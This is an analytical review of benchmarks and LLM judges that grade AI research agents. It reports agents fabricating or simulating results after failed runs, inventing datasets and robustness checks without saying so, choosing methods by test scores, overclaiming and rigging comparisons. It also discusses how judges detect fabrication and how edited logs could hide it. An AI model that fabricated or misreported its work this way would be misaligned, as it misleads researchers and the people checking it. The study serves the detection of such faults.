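ARE-bench, released in November 2026, reports both the average score and the share of tasks in which the agent passed every item. Its 75 tasks come from real research projects in which a researcher had asked an agent for help, for example to repair a script or add a table to a paper. The agent receives the unfinished project, including old drafts and failed attempts. Each task has about 16 items.

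| Model | Average share of items passed | Tasks with every item passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.3% | 39.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 85.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 25.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score almost the same on the first measure but are 17 points apart on the second. If GPT-6.1-Sol had failed items at random, only about 31% of its attempts would have been perfect, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

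Sometimes the few failed items are the ones that matter. In one task, agents had to repair a model that matches images to three-dimensional scans, following the method in a paper. Two attempts got the training running again. One passed all 20 items. The other passed 16, but it had changed how the model calculates its error and how it labels overlapping regions, so it no longer followed the paper's method.

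The choice of items also affects which models score well. Lin and colleagues first counted only the items on the current request and general professional standards, and three models each passed every item on about 69% of tasks. When they added items from the researcher's earlier requests and the project's files, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell to 40.0% and Kimi-K3 to 28.4%, although neither the work nor the judge's verdicts had changed.

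The stricter measure is also more sensitive to the choice of judge. Lin and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek and Qwen, grade the same work. The models agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72. That is good agreement, but it leaves about one disagreement per attempt, which can be enough to turn a perfect attempt into a failed one. In 91% of the disagreements, DeepSeek failed the item and Qwen passed it. Lin and colleagues have no independent human grades yet, so it is unclear which judge was right.

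### Checklists written by language models

Each PaperBench checklist takes weeks to write, so it would be useful if language models could write them. Starace and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that the models were good at summarising papers but couldn't produce a reliable checklist from start to finish.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, tested the idea more systematically. They had two models write checklists for replicating papers, using four methods. They then checked whether the items had similar meanings to those in the reference checklists, and whether grading with the two kinds of checklist gave similar scores.

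The methods that gave the models extra help substantially improved the match in scores, and the best came close to the human baseline, but the items became only a little more similar. This is possible because two different lists can both give good work high marks and poor work low marks. A model's checklist could therefore be good enough for ranking agents but a poor guide to what a particular agent got wrong.

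Hong and colleagues also found that the models' items were often too detailed, adapted less well to different fields, and tended to produce scores that were too high. The excess detail could itself inflate scores. For example, if a project passes five of ten human-written items, it scores 50%. If a model splits each of the five passed items into four easy steps but leaves the failed ones whole, the project passes 20 of 25 items and scores 80%. Weighting by branch, as PaperBench does, would prevent this.

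Similarity of meaning is an unreliable measure because it depends on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written checklists for answers to health questions with expert-written ones. The match score was about 0.5 under one definition of a match and as low as 0.1 under a stricter one.

In a more practical test, they had a model edit its answers to satisfy every item on the model-written checklist, then checked whether the answers also passed more of the experts' items. The answers did not improve on the experts' items with checklists from Qwen3.8-27B, and improved only slightly with those from Opus 5. But when the model edited its answers to fail the model-written items, they also did substantially worse on the experts' items. If this also holds for research, a model-written checklist could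 be useful for detecting that an agent has got worse, but a bad target for training it to do better.

A poor checklist can make a judge less accurate than having no checklist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, cites an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. GPT-4o is an old model, and even without rubrics it was not much better than guessing on this test. The survey also reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by an average of 27% on a set of difficult comparisons, for models that included state-of-the-art ones.

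Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *EXP-Bench* by having language models extract experiments from 51 papers and find the scripts that carry them out. They then ran the scripts and compared the outputs with the papers, and a person briefly reviewed each task. This produced 461 tasks with 12,737 items. Running the scripts can expose an error that a reviewer reading the checklist would miss, but it can't show whether the model picked the most important parts of the experiment.

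### Missing evidence and forbidden shortcuts

A grader also needs a rule for claims it can't verify. In ARE-bench, an item gets zero if the necessary file is missing, the judge can't trace a claim to its source, or the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. The zero applies only to that item, but it stops the task from counting as fully passed.

Leaving unverifiable items out of the average would reward agents for hiding things. An agent whose code correctly covers six of a paper's ten claims would score 100%, instead of the 60% it gets if the other four count as zero. *SA-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for replicating papers, has its judge filter out claims that no code supports, then grade the rest from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Its formula divides by the total number of claims, so the filtered ones presumably count as zero.

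Lin and colleagues tested their evidence rule by grading an empty submission and a fabricated one that looked complete but had false content. The empty one had to score close to zero, and the fabricated one clearly below genuine attempts. Any developer of a research grader could easily run the same test to check whether a convincing write-up is enough to get good marks.

PaperBench's judge doesn't see the source code when it grades a result item, so it might pass numbers that the code printed without running an experiment. The judge could catch this when it grades the code items, but the agent would lose credit only for those items.

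EXP-Bench checks for fabrication before it runs anything. An agent receives a research question, an outline of the method, and the original code with important scripts removed. A language model then reads the execution log for three forbidden behaviours:

- opening the original paper
- using version control to switch to another copy of the code, which could reveal the missing scripts
- using fake, hard-coded or placeholder data in place of real results

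The first two are benchmark rules, since researchers normally read earlier papers and code. The third would be a serious fault in any research output. Kon and colleagues found that some agents often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, and still got fairly high marks for design and implementation.

The scores also fall as conditions are added. The average was 20.6% with only the log check, 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, 0.4% when the implementation did too, and 0.2% when the code also had to run. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models would presumably do much better.

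Kon and colleagues argue that combining conditions also makes scores steadier, because it excludes lucky conclusions that lack a sound design and scripts that run but do the wrong thing. Excluding these cases is a good reason to combine conditions. The steadier scores are weaker evidence for doing so, since scores that are nearly all zero have little room to vary.

EXP-Bench automatically discards any project its log check flags, before running the code, so a false alarm can eliminate a project that broke no rule. PaperBench is more cautious in enforcing its own ban on looking at the authors' code. A simple text search flags any forbidden web address in an agent's log, and a person then decides whether the agent broke the rule. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 attempts this way. With so few cases, human review takes little work, and it prevents an agent from losing all its marks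 because a forbidden address appeared in a list of search results.

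## Auditing AI-written papers with and without their logs and code

An LLM judge that reads only the finished paper does barely better than chance at finding several common faults in AI-run research. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested a judge with and without the execution logs and code. Half of the cases had a fault, so guessing would score 50%. The judge was right in 53.7% of cases with the paper alone, and in 81.5% when it also had the logs and code.

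These figures come from the version published in October 2026. An earlier version from September 2025 reports a smaller gain, from 51.4% to 74.0%, but gives fuller results for each fault.

### Four faults and an invented task

Luo and colleagues first tested whether AI research systems commit four faults that are also common in human research:

| Fault | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | Testing a method on datasets that make it look good | Offer 20 datasets of known difficulty and ask for four |
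| Data leakage | Letting information from the test data into training or tuning | Mislabel some test data, which limits the accuracy an honest method can reach |
| Metric misuse | Reporting the most flattering measure instead of the most suitable one | Offer two equally good measures and make one of them come out lower |
| Selection after the fact | Trying several versions on the test data and reporting the winner | Reverse the versions' test scores and see which one the system picks |

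A project can have one of these faults and still be coherent and reproducible. If a system tries five versions on the test data and reports the best, its code can match its write-up exactly and a rerun will give the same score, but that score will be too high. If the five versions are equally accurate and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.2 points above its true accuracy on average.

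Luo and colleagues invented the research task so that the systems couldn't rely on anything they had memorised from the internet. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. For instance, a rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth shape is red, the number of squares is even, and the first triangle comes before the first circle. The systems had to design a method for predicting which rows the rule accepts, test it and write a paper. Inventing the task also let the researchers control how hard each dataset was and how many labels were wrong.

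They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The second wrote a paper that an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted.

### What the two systems did

Neither system chose benchmarks well. In the 945 runs where Agent Laboratory made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list 82.4% of the time, even though the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels until it was given the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The share of easy datasets among its choices then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required the system to explain how the datasets suited its algorithm's strengths.

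To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would suggest leakage. They found no clear case of a system using the test labels, but they did find systems changing the data without disclosing it.

In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 scored above the limit after using only part of the data or making up its own, and three of those scores were exactly 100%. Some of the papers didn't mention the change. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither case. In one of them it invented a dataset, giving faster training or prototyping as the reason in its log. That run scored only 66%, below the limit of 70%, so a reader looking for impossible scores would have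 missed the invented dataset, which could be discovered only from the log.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI research systems behave honestly, has a similar trap. It counts a test accuracy well above 70% as fabrication unless the system discloses a reason for it.

For the test of metric misuse, one measure gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. The shape-weighted accuracy is

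$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{I}(y_i = \hat{y}_i)}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

where $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in row $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the prediction $\hat{y}_i$ matches the label $y_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Mislabelling 30% of the rows with all four shapes lowers this measure more than the colour-weighted one.

When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including those where the colour measure looked better. With the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used measures of its own, such as training loss. This reporting is careless, but Luo and colleagues reasonably see no sign of deliberate manipulation, since a system choosing flattering numbers would have dropped whichever measure came out lower.

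The clearest fault was choosing a version of a method after seeing its test scores. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between versions using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues ranked five versions of each of 20 projects by their training and validation scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the lowest-ranked version had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices before and after this change. Each column of the table covers 200 choices.

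| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst version to choosing it about half the time. The cause is that, in both systems, the language model that rates the versions is given their test scores. Developers could probably fix much of this by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice. The experiment doesn't show how often validation and test scores conflict this sharply in real projects, where the best version in validation will usually also do well on the test data.

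### The audit

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect these faults. For the earlier version of the audit, they built 200 cases for each fault, half with the fault and half without. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It received the task, the paper and four rules, such as checking whether the system had ignored harder benchmarks without justification. In half of the tests, it also received the logs and code. It had to answer yes or no and justify its answer with direct evidence, so each fault worked like a single checklist item with a rationale.

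| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Flaws caught | False alarms | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
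| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

"False alarms" here means the share of sound projects that the judge flagged. With the paper alone, the judge flagged 47.0% of flawed projects and 44.3% of sound ones, so its flags were close to random. MechEvalAgent also did much worse when it couldn't run code, but its restricted versions erred by failing far too many items.

F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.48 to 0.75, and from 0.42 to 0.81 in the published version. That version adds a fifth fault, which Luo and colleagues call dataset fabrication. It covers the undisclosed subsets and invented datasets they had found while looking for leakage.

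Poor benchmark choice was the easiest fault to detect from the paper alone, probably because a paper normally names its benchmarks. It also had the most false alarms once the judge had the logs and code. Whether a benchmark is too easy for the research question is a matter of judgement, even with those extra files.

The judge missed a third of the cases of selection after the fact, even with records of every version the system had tried. The prompt's wording may partly explain this. The prompt printed in the earlier version describes selection after the fact but ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the judge saw the same wording, some of its misses could be correct answers about data leakage.

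The bigger problem is that Luo and colleagues had to plant some of the faults, because neither system leaked test data or clearly misused metrics. For leakage, they changed a project's code so that the training data included the test data, then altered the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If they left it unchanged, the judge that saw only the paper could not have detected the leakage, and its accuracy of 45.5% is what we should expect from guessing.

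Adding logs and code raised accuracy by an average of 29.5 points on the planted faults, leakage and metric misuse, and by about 16 points on the two faults that occurred naturally. The smaller gain is still substantial, and is probably a better guide to how much logs and code would help with real projects.

Altering the logs also shows how much the audit depends on accurate records. The judge accepted edited logs as evidence of a fault, and would presumably also accept logs edited to hide one. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with AI-generated papers. This requirement would work better if the logs came from software the research agent can't edit.

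The audit also covers only two systems, one artificial task and faults that the judge was prompted to look for. Luo and colleagues describe it as a set of prompts for specific faults, which may not work on subtler or unfamiliar ones. The judge in the earlier version is now an old model, and a current one might make fewer mistakes with the same files. An agent judge, like the one in AutoResearchEval (another system for grading AI research), could also open the files it needs instead of receiving everything in one prompt.

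### MLR-Bench: judges that read the experiment log

Luo and colleagues found systems using the wrong data. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found the more basic problem that many experiments had never produced the reported results.

MLR-Bench has 201 research tasks based on machine-learning workshop topics. Chen and colleagues picked ten suitable for experiments and gave them to Claude Code, running on the 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the results came from synthetic or placeholder data. With only ten tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, but even 44% would be alarming.

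The logs show that the agent would hit an error or missing software, fail to fix the problem, and generate simulated results instead. It did this even when explicitly instructed not to make up results.

Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the work from 1 to 10 on qualities such as soundness and novelty, and the benchmark averaged their scores. For the experiments, the judges read the execution log and answered a true-or-false question about whether the work contained fabricated or incorrect content. For complete papers, they received the code.

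Human reviewers relied mostly on the paper but still caught some of the invented results. One noticed that a paper reported 0.65 on a measure where random sampling should score close to 0.5. In another case, the reviewer suspected that the results were unrealistically good, and the judges found the reason in the code. Chen and colleagues say the judges detected more invented results than the reviewers did because the judges could look at the code and logs. But they didn't test the same judges without those files, so this is weaker evidence than the audit by Luo and colleagues.

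To compare the judges with people, Chen and colleagues recruited ten experts who had reviewed for major conferences and assigned two to each paper. The gap between the judges' score and a person's score was not significantly larger than the gap between two people's scores. Using two experts per paper is a better design than MechEvalAgent's one per project. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, so the result doesn't establish that the judges are as good as a second reviewer.

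The average also hides a large disagreement between the judges. On soundness, the judges averaged 3.73 out of 10 and the experts averaged 4.42, but Gemini averaged about 2.3 and Claude 5.2. The judges' combined score is close to the experts' partly because Gemini was harsher than the experts and Claude was more generous.

They even disagreed about which research system was better. Each judge gave overall scores to ten papers by The AI Scientist v2 and ten by MLR-Agent, the benchmark's own system:

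| Judge | AI Scientist v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 2.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.95 |

The averages suggest that the two systems are similar in quality, but neither judge rated them as similar. The judges may have disagreed because Claude favoured its own work, as MLR-Agent used the same Claude model to run its experiments. Ten papers per system are too few to tell. A specific finding, such as that the results in a table came from placeholder data, is much more informative here than an average of two scores.

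Chen and colleagues later had the judges look for specific errors in the same papers, and human annotators checked the evidence. More than half of each system's papers contained invented results, and more than half described methods that the code didn't contain. Half of MLR-Agent's papers also cited work that didn't exist. The annotators saw the judges' evidence before deciding, so their agreement wasn't independent, though it is easy to confirm that a cited work doesn't exist.

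### Checking each number against the code

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues), a later system by the same lead author, uses a coding agent to list every numerical result in a paper and compare it with the code. The agent runs the code if reading it isn't enough. Across 144 AI-generated papers with 6,978 results, it verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

"Fabricated" here covers any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output, including wrong formulas and ordinary bugs, so it is a strong word for some of these cases. Others are fabrication in the usual sense. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its code set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Another paper claimed a difference of about 10 percentage points, while the project's own results file recorded 2.2. A reader with that file could find the mistake without rerunning anything.

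In a sample of 30 papers, experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that FabScore reported using Claude Code, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't search for fabrications that it had missed, so Chen and colleagues give no figure for recall, but their results suggest an upper limit. When FabScore used OpenAI's Codex on the same papers, the experts confirmed 270 of the 337 fabrications it reported. If both versions counted results in the same way, the papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and the version with Claude Code found at most 53% of them. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because it raised fewer false alarms. That makes sense for accusations this serious, but it means their fabrication rates are probably too low.

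FabScore also gives a more realistic test of what reviewers miss without checking the code. Of the 144 papers, 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors. AI reviewers had already assessed these submissions. FabScore found 1,027 fabrications in 38 of them, and the AI reviews had raised concerns about only 142, or 13.8%. Of the reviews that caught something, nearly two-thirds did so by noticing that the paper contradicted itself, and about 4% by noticing a mismatch with the code. Nobody planted these fabrications, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the audit by Luo and colleagues. However, the reviewers were writing general reviews and might have found more if asked to look for fabrication.

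### How often a flag is right

Half of the cases in Luo and colleagues' audit had a fault. In practice the share could be much lower or higher, and this changes what a flag means. If $b$ is the share of projects with a fault, $t$ the share of flawed projects that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of sound projects that it flags, then the chance that a flagged project really is flawed is

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

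Suppose 10 of 100 projects are flawed. At the rates from the earlier version of the audit, a judge with logs and code flags about 8 of the flawed projects and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so about 22% of its flags are right. With the paper alone, it flags about 5 flawed projects and 40 sound ones, so about 11% of its flags are right, close to the 10% expected from picking projects at random.

The published version doesn't state the judge's overall detection and false-positive rates in the text, but its accuracy and F1 imply that the judge caught roughly 79% of flaws and flagged 16% of sound projects. About 36% of its flags would then be correct, which is an improvement, though most of the projects it flagged would still be sound.

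A fabrication rate of one in ten papers may be optimistic. FabScore found fabrications in 10% of papers by FARS (the newest system in the comparison), 43% of those by the original AI Scientist, and 81.5% of the rejected Agents4Science submissions. *FARS* (2026) describes having human experts review the system's papers rather than relying on automated reviewers, alongside an integrity audit that uses each project's code and other files.

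Other evidence points to a much higher rate. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a December 2026 study in which 84% of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower figure from SciIntegrity-Bench, where 34.2% of 231 runs failed or gave flawed output, but that benchmark deliberately puts systems in situations that encourage cheating. These studies count different faults, so their rates aren't directly comparable with each other or with the audit's, but they show that the plausible range is very wide.

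The table applies the rates from the earlier version of the audit across that range. The last column gives the share of flawed projects among those the judge did not flag.

| Projects with a fault | Flags that are right, paper alone | Flags that are right, with logs and code | Unflagged projects that are flawed, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 51% | 72% | 24% |
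| 84% | 85% | 93% | 62% |

The judge's flags are unreliable when faults are rare, though an unflagged project is probably fine. When faults are common, the flags are usually right, but most unflagged projects are flawed too. To find out how common faults are, a conference needs someone to carefully check a random sample of its papers, including some that the judge did not flag.

The calculation covers one fault at a time, which makes the judge look better than it would in use. A real audit would check every project for all four faults. If the false alarms were independent, the chance that a completely sound project gets at least one flag, even with logs and code, would be

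$$1 - 0.58 \times 0.78 \times 0.71 \times 0.73 \approx 77\%$$

Rejecting papers automatically on a flag would therefore be a bad policy. The flags are more useful for showing a reviewer where to look, provided each one cites evidence that is quick to check. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a script sets the success rate to 0.85. Deciding whether a benchmark was too easy takes much longer, and the judge raised the most false alarms on that question.

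## AutoResearchEval: judges that write reports backed by evidence

In AutoResearchEval, released in August 2026, an agent judge writes a long report on each research project and must back every fault with something a reader can look up, such as a log line, a file name or a number. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* to study what goes wrong in 800 runs by AI research agents, and compared its findings with those of human experts on 50 of the runs.

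### 800 runs and 45 ways to fail

The 100 tasks come from published papers in seven fields, including biology, geophysics and materials science. An agent receives what was known before the paper and the question the paper addressed, but not its conclusions. One question is whether volcanic ash can bury enough soil carbon to offset the eruption's emissions. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a measurable target, such as beating a published score.

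Eight agent set-ups attempted every task once. Six ran different models in Claude Code, and the other two used OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent had to plan the research, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a paper and review it. This took 92 steps on average.

Experts read complete runs and sorted the faults they saw into 45 failure patterns. These were the five most common across the 800 runs:

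| Pattern | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness | Named a severe flaw in its own review and left it in place | 82.5% |
| Overclaiming | Exaggerated its findings and hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Method–conclusion disconnect | Drew a conclusion that the experiment does not support | 77.5% |
| Implementation discrepancy | Wrote code that differs from the method it described | 72.1% |
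| Circular validation | Tested a claim on data or assumptions that guaranteed success | 69.0% |

Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of all the failures, so most of the trouble was in research whose code ran.

The instructions may partly explain the 82.5%. The published prompt told agents to hedge their conclusions if the evidence was weak, and to finish by adding a sceptical peer review that named the paper's weakest point. It had no step for revising the paper after the review, so an agent that followed it literally would often name a flaw and stop.

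### One run through the judge

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted a task called echonet_lvef, which apparently involved estimating how well a heart pumps from ultrasound. The agent chose a suitable model, started training it in the background and ended its turn, expecting the system to wake it later. The system shut down before the training finished, so the agent delivered no predictions.

The judge is Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code. It starts a new session for each run, so it can't carry over assumptions from other runs. Its evidence package contains the task, the full execution log, the agent's final files, any scores the agent had requested, the source code of the scoring program and the correct answers, where these exist. Some logs exceed four million characters, so the judge has a tool for finding the relevant parts. It can rerun code but can't search the web, and it normally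 has 90 minutes.

In the ultrasound run, a status file recorded "success", but the training log was empty. The judge concluded that "success" meant only that the program had closed without an error. It reported a failure to deliver and kept this separate from the quality of the science. It also gave the agent credit for measuring its training speed carefully. The agent's first test took 14.67 seconds per step. The agent identified most of this as start-up time, measured again and got 0.10 seconds, then switched to real data and settled on a more cautious estimate of 0.22 seconds.

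Every report has the same format. It opens with the main verdict, a short history of the run and a section on what the agent did well. The judge then writes one section for each stage of research and another for faults that spread from stage to stage. For each issue, the judge has to explain what the agent did, why it matters and the most charitable reading, and then cite the evidence. Near the end, the judge marks each main claim in the agent's paper pass, partial or fail, which makes a checklist with new items for every run.

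Fei and colleagues also gave the judge nine rules, based on mistakes in earlier rounds:

| Rule, in short | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Judge the final version of the code | Blaming the agent for a draft it threw away |
| Check sizes and units, and rerun only what is suspicious and cheap | Accepting an impossible number, or running out of time |
| Credit real strengths | Treating an honest negative result as a failure |
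| Record any judgement you withdraw | Hiding the judge's own errors |
| Judge each run on its own terms | Reusing conclusions from other runs |
| Check whether the agent had read the source paper | Mistaking a copied answer for an independent finding |
| Ask whether the agent searched enough | Accepting "no data available" as an excuse |
| Look up every citation in the agent's search log | Believing in an invented source |
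| Give no credit for a flaw the agent named but did not fix | Being won over by a candid self-review |

An ordinary program then checks the quality of the judge's report, so the same report always gets the same result. The report must have at least 16,000 characters and 28 issues, and at least 85% of the issues must cite some evidence. The program also limits repeated phrases and text copied from the agent's files. If a report fails, the judge has to write a new one with at least five more issues.

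Once a report passes, a language model matches each issue to one of the 45 patterns, or to none. In the ultrasound run, it labelled the missing predictions an "engineering delivery failure".

### Two faults hidden in the code

The judge's access to files matters most when a paper describes work that the agent never did. In one project, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two historical texts, one by Dugdale and one by Estabrook, on the influence of heredity and environment. The agent wrote in its report that it had catalogued 30 statements about environment in Dugdale and 14 about heredity in Estabrook as a robustness check.

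The judge found no such catalogue. The code contains only 10 features for environment and 11 for heredity, which the agent itself scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The missing code isn't conclusive, because an agent could in principle count statements while reading. But the word "robustness" appears in the log only where the agent was drafting the report. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts in full, although the log shows that its downloads were cut off.

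A simpler LLM judge had given this project 1.0, the highest possible score, on every quality it graded, but it never compared the report with the code. When a grader reads only the report, an invented check that sounds sensible can only help the project's score.

The other example is a rigged comparison. An agent running on MiniMax M3 compared two ways of forecasting an hourly quantity. A simple tree-based model had an average error of 5.95%, while an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, had an error of 48.79%. The agent concluded that the simple model was 8.2 times better and that deep learning was unnecessary.

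In the code, the agent gave the tree model the values from 1, 3, 24 and 168 hours earlier. It gave the LSTM only the weather and the time, with a comment that the past values "go to the shallow model only". The agent then found in its own analysis that the value one hour earlier was the most useful input. The LSTM couldn't remember values it never received, though a charitable reading is that the agent expected it to, because these networks are supposed to remember the past by themselves.

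The judge had to notice that the two models received different inputs and understand why that made the comparison unfair. A test of reproducibility alone would miss this problem, because a rerun would give the same 8.2. Checking the conclusion against the numbers would also miss it, because they match.

### Agreement with experts on 50 runs

Three experts labelled 50 runs with the 45 patterns, and the judge assessed the same runs independently. Fei and colleagues also tested a single call to Opus 5 with only the run's transcript as input. In the table, the experts' labels count as correct.

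| Measure | Single call, transcript only | Agent judge, all files |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The single call was right 84.6% of the time while missing more than a third of the failures. This is possible because most patterns are absent from any one run. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision, $R$ recall and $b$ the share of patterns that the experts marked as present, then

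$$1 - A = b\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right]$$

The agent judge's figures give a $b$ of about 0.24, or 11 of the 45 patterns per run, and the single call's figures give almost the same result. A judge that never reported a failure would therefore have been right about 76% of the time, so 84.6% is only a modest improvement.

Fei and colleagues conclude from the gain in recall that a judge needs access to the files. That is probably true, but their experiment also gave the agent judge detailed rules, a fixed format and up to 90 turns to work in. The audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah is better evidence because access to the logs and code was the only difference.

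The experts agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.85, so the judge was not quite as good a second grader as another expert. But they reached 0.85 only in the last of five rounds of labelling, after refining the categories until they agreed. The 50 runs therefore helped shape the definitions used to test the judge. Both kappas could be lower on new runs, and the experts could test this just by labelling another sample with the categories fixed.

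The result is also less certain because a language model helped the experts decide whether the judge's findings matched theirs, and because Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for individual patterns. They say that failures with concrete evidence in the files are easier to label than failures of reasoning, and they treat their figures for reasoning failures as less reliable. The most common pattern, uncorrected self-awareness, is a reasoning failure, but it should be one of the easier ones to confirm because a reader can compare the agent's review with its conclusion.

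### At least 28 faults in every report

The judge's instructions are to find 25 to 40 distinct issues in each run, but the quality check normally rejects any report with fewer than 28 issues, or fewer than ten about the experiments. The judge may report fewer if a single bug or a system failure ruined the run. There is no such exception for good research, so the judge would still have to find at least 28 issues in a nearly flawless project.

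The minimum for each stage makes the judge examine the whole run. When Fei and colleagues simply asked a model to criticise a run, it concentrated on whatever was most noticeable in the last part of the transcript. The judge also has instructions not to split one issue into three. But many of the rejected first drafts had only just missed a minimum for length or number of issues, and the judge then had to find at least five more issues, some of which are likely to be weak.

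In the test on 50 runs, the judge's precision and recall imply that it reported about 10 patterns per run, but across all 800 runs it averaged 15.9. That difference is surprisingly large, since the 50 runs were supposed to be representative. Perhaps the judge worked under looser requirements in the test, or Fei and colleagues calculated the test figures in some other way. If the judge does report about 50% more patterns in normal use, its precision there could be well below 85.4%.

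Requiring a minimum number of issues per report could also make agents look more alike than they are. The average number of patterns per run ranged only from 14.0 for Opus 4.8 to 18.2 for Qwen3.7-Max. Fei and colleagues argue that the same failures recur in every set-up because current models don't habitually check their own work. But we'd also expect similar totals if every report has to contain a similar number of faults.

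The minimum doesn't determine which faults the judge finds, so differences in how often particular patterns appear are more informative. For example, the judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs by Opus 4.8, 3 by Sonnet 5 and 36 by Qwen3.7-Max. The length of the reports is unlikely to explain that gap.

The totals also count some flaws more than once. In one project, an agent simulated farmers who sold through either private buyers or cooperatives. It set payment reliability at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, then reported a gap between the two as a finding. A judge could classify this as circular validation, an unfalsifiable hypothesis or a paper without substance. Because the agent admitted the problem in its own review, the flaw could also count as uncorrected self-awareness.

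With so many patterns available, a judge can find fault with opposite choices. In a project on detecting slips, an agent asked whether its artificial data were too difficult and decided they weren't. The judge called this confirmation bias. Another agent warned that poor artificial data might explain its negative result, and that warning became the example of "hallucinated reviewing", or inventing flaws in sound work. Fei and colleagues admit that this second case is borderline and that they found almost no real examples of hallucinated reviewing.

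Some failures may come from the tasks. Given the same task, Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 both studied how small firms adopt technology, and the judge faulted both for not calculating a prediction error, the quantity in the original paper. Both models interpreted the task the same way without being given that paper's results, so the task may have been unclear. Fei and colleagues say they judge open-ended research on its rigour and consistency instead of its agreement with a known answer, but in cases like this the known answer seems to have influenced the verdict.

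### When people approve the judge's reasons

A report is easier to check than a bare verdict. Someone who doubts that the forecasting comparison was rigged can open the code and look at two lists of inputs. The agent's developers also learn what to fix, as they do from MechEvalAgent's more specific rationales. Checking every issue takes much longer. At two minutes each, 28 issues would take almost an hour.

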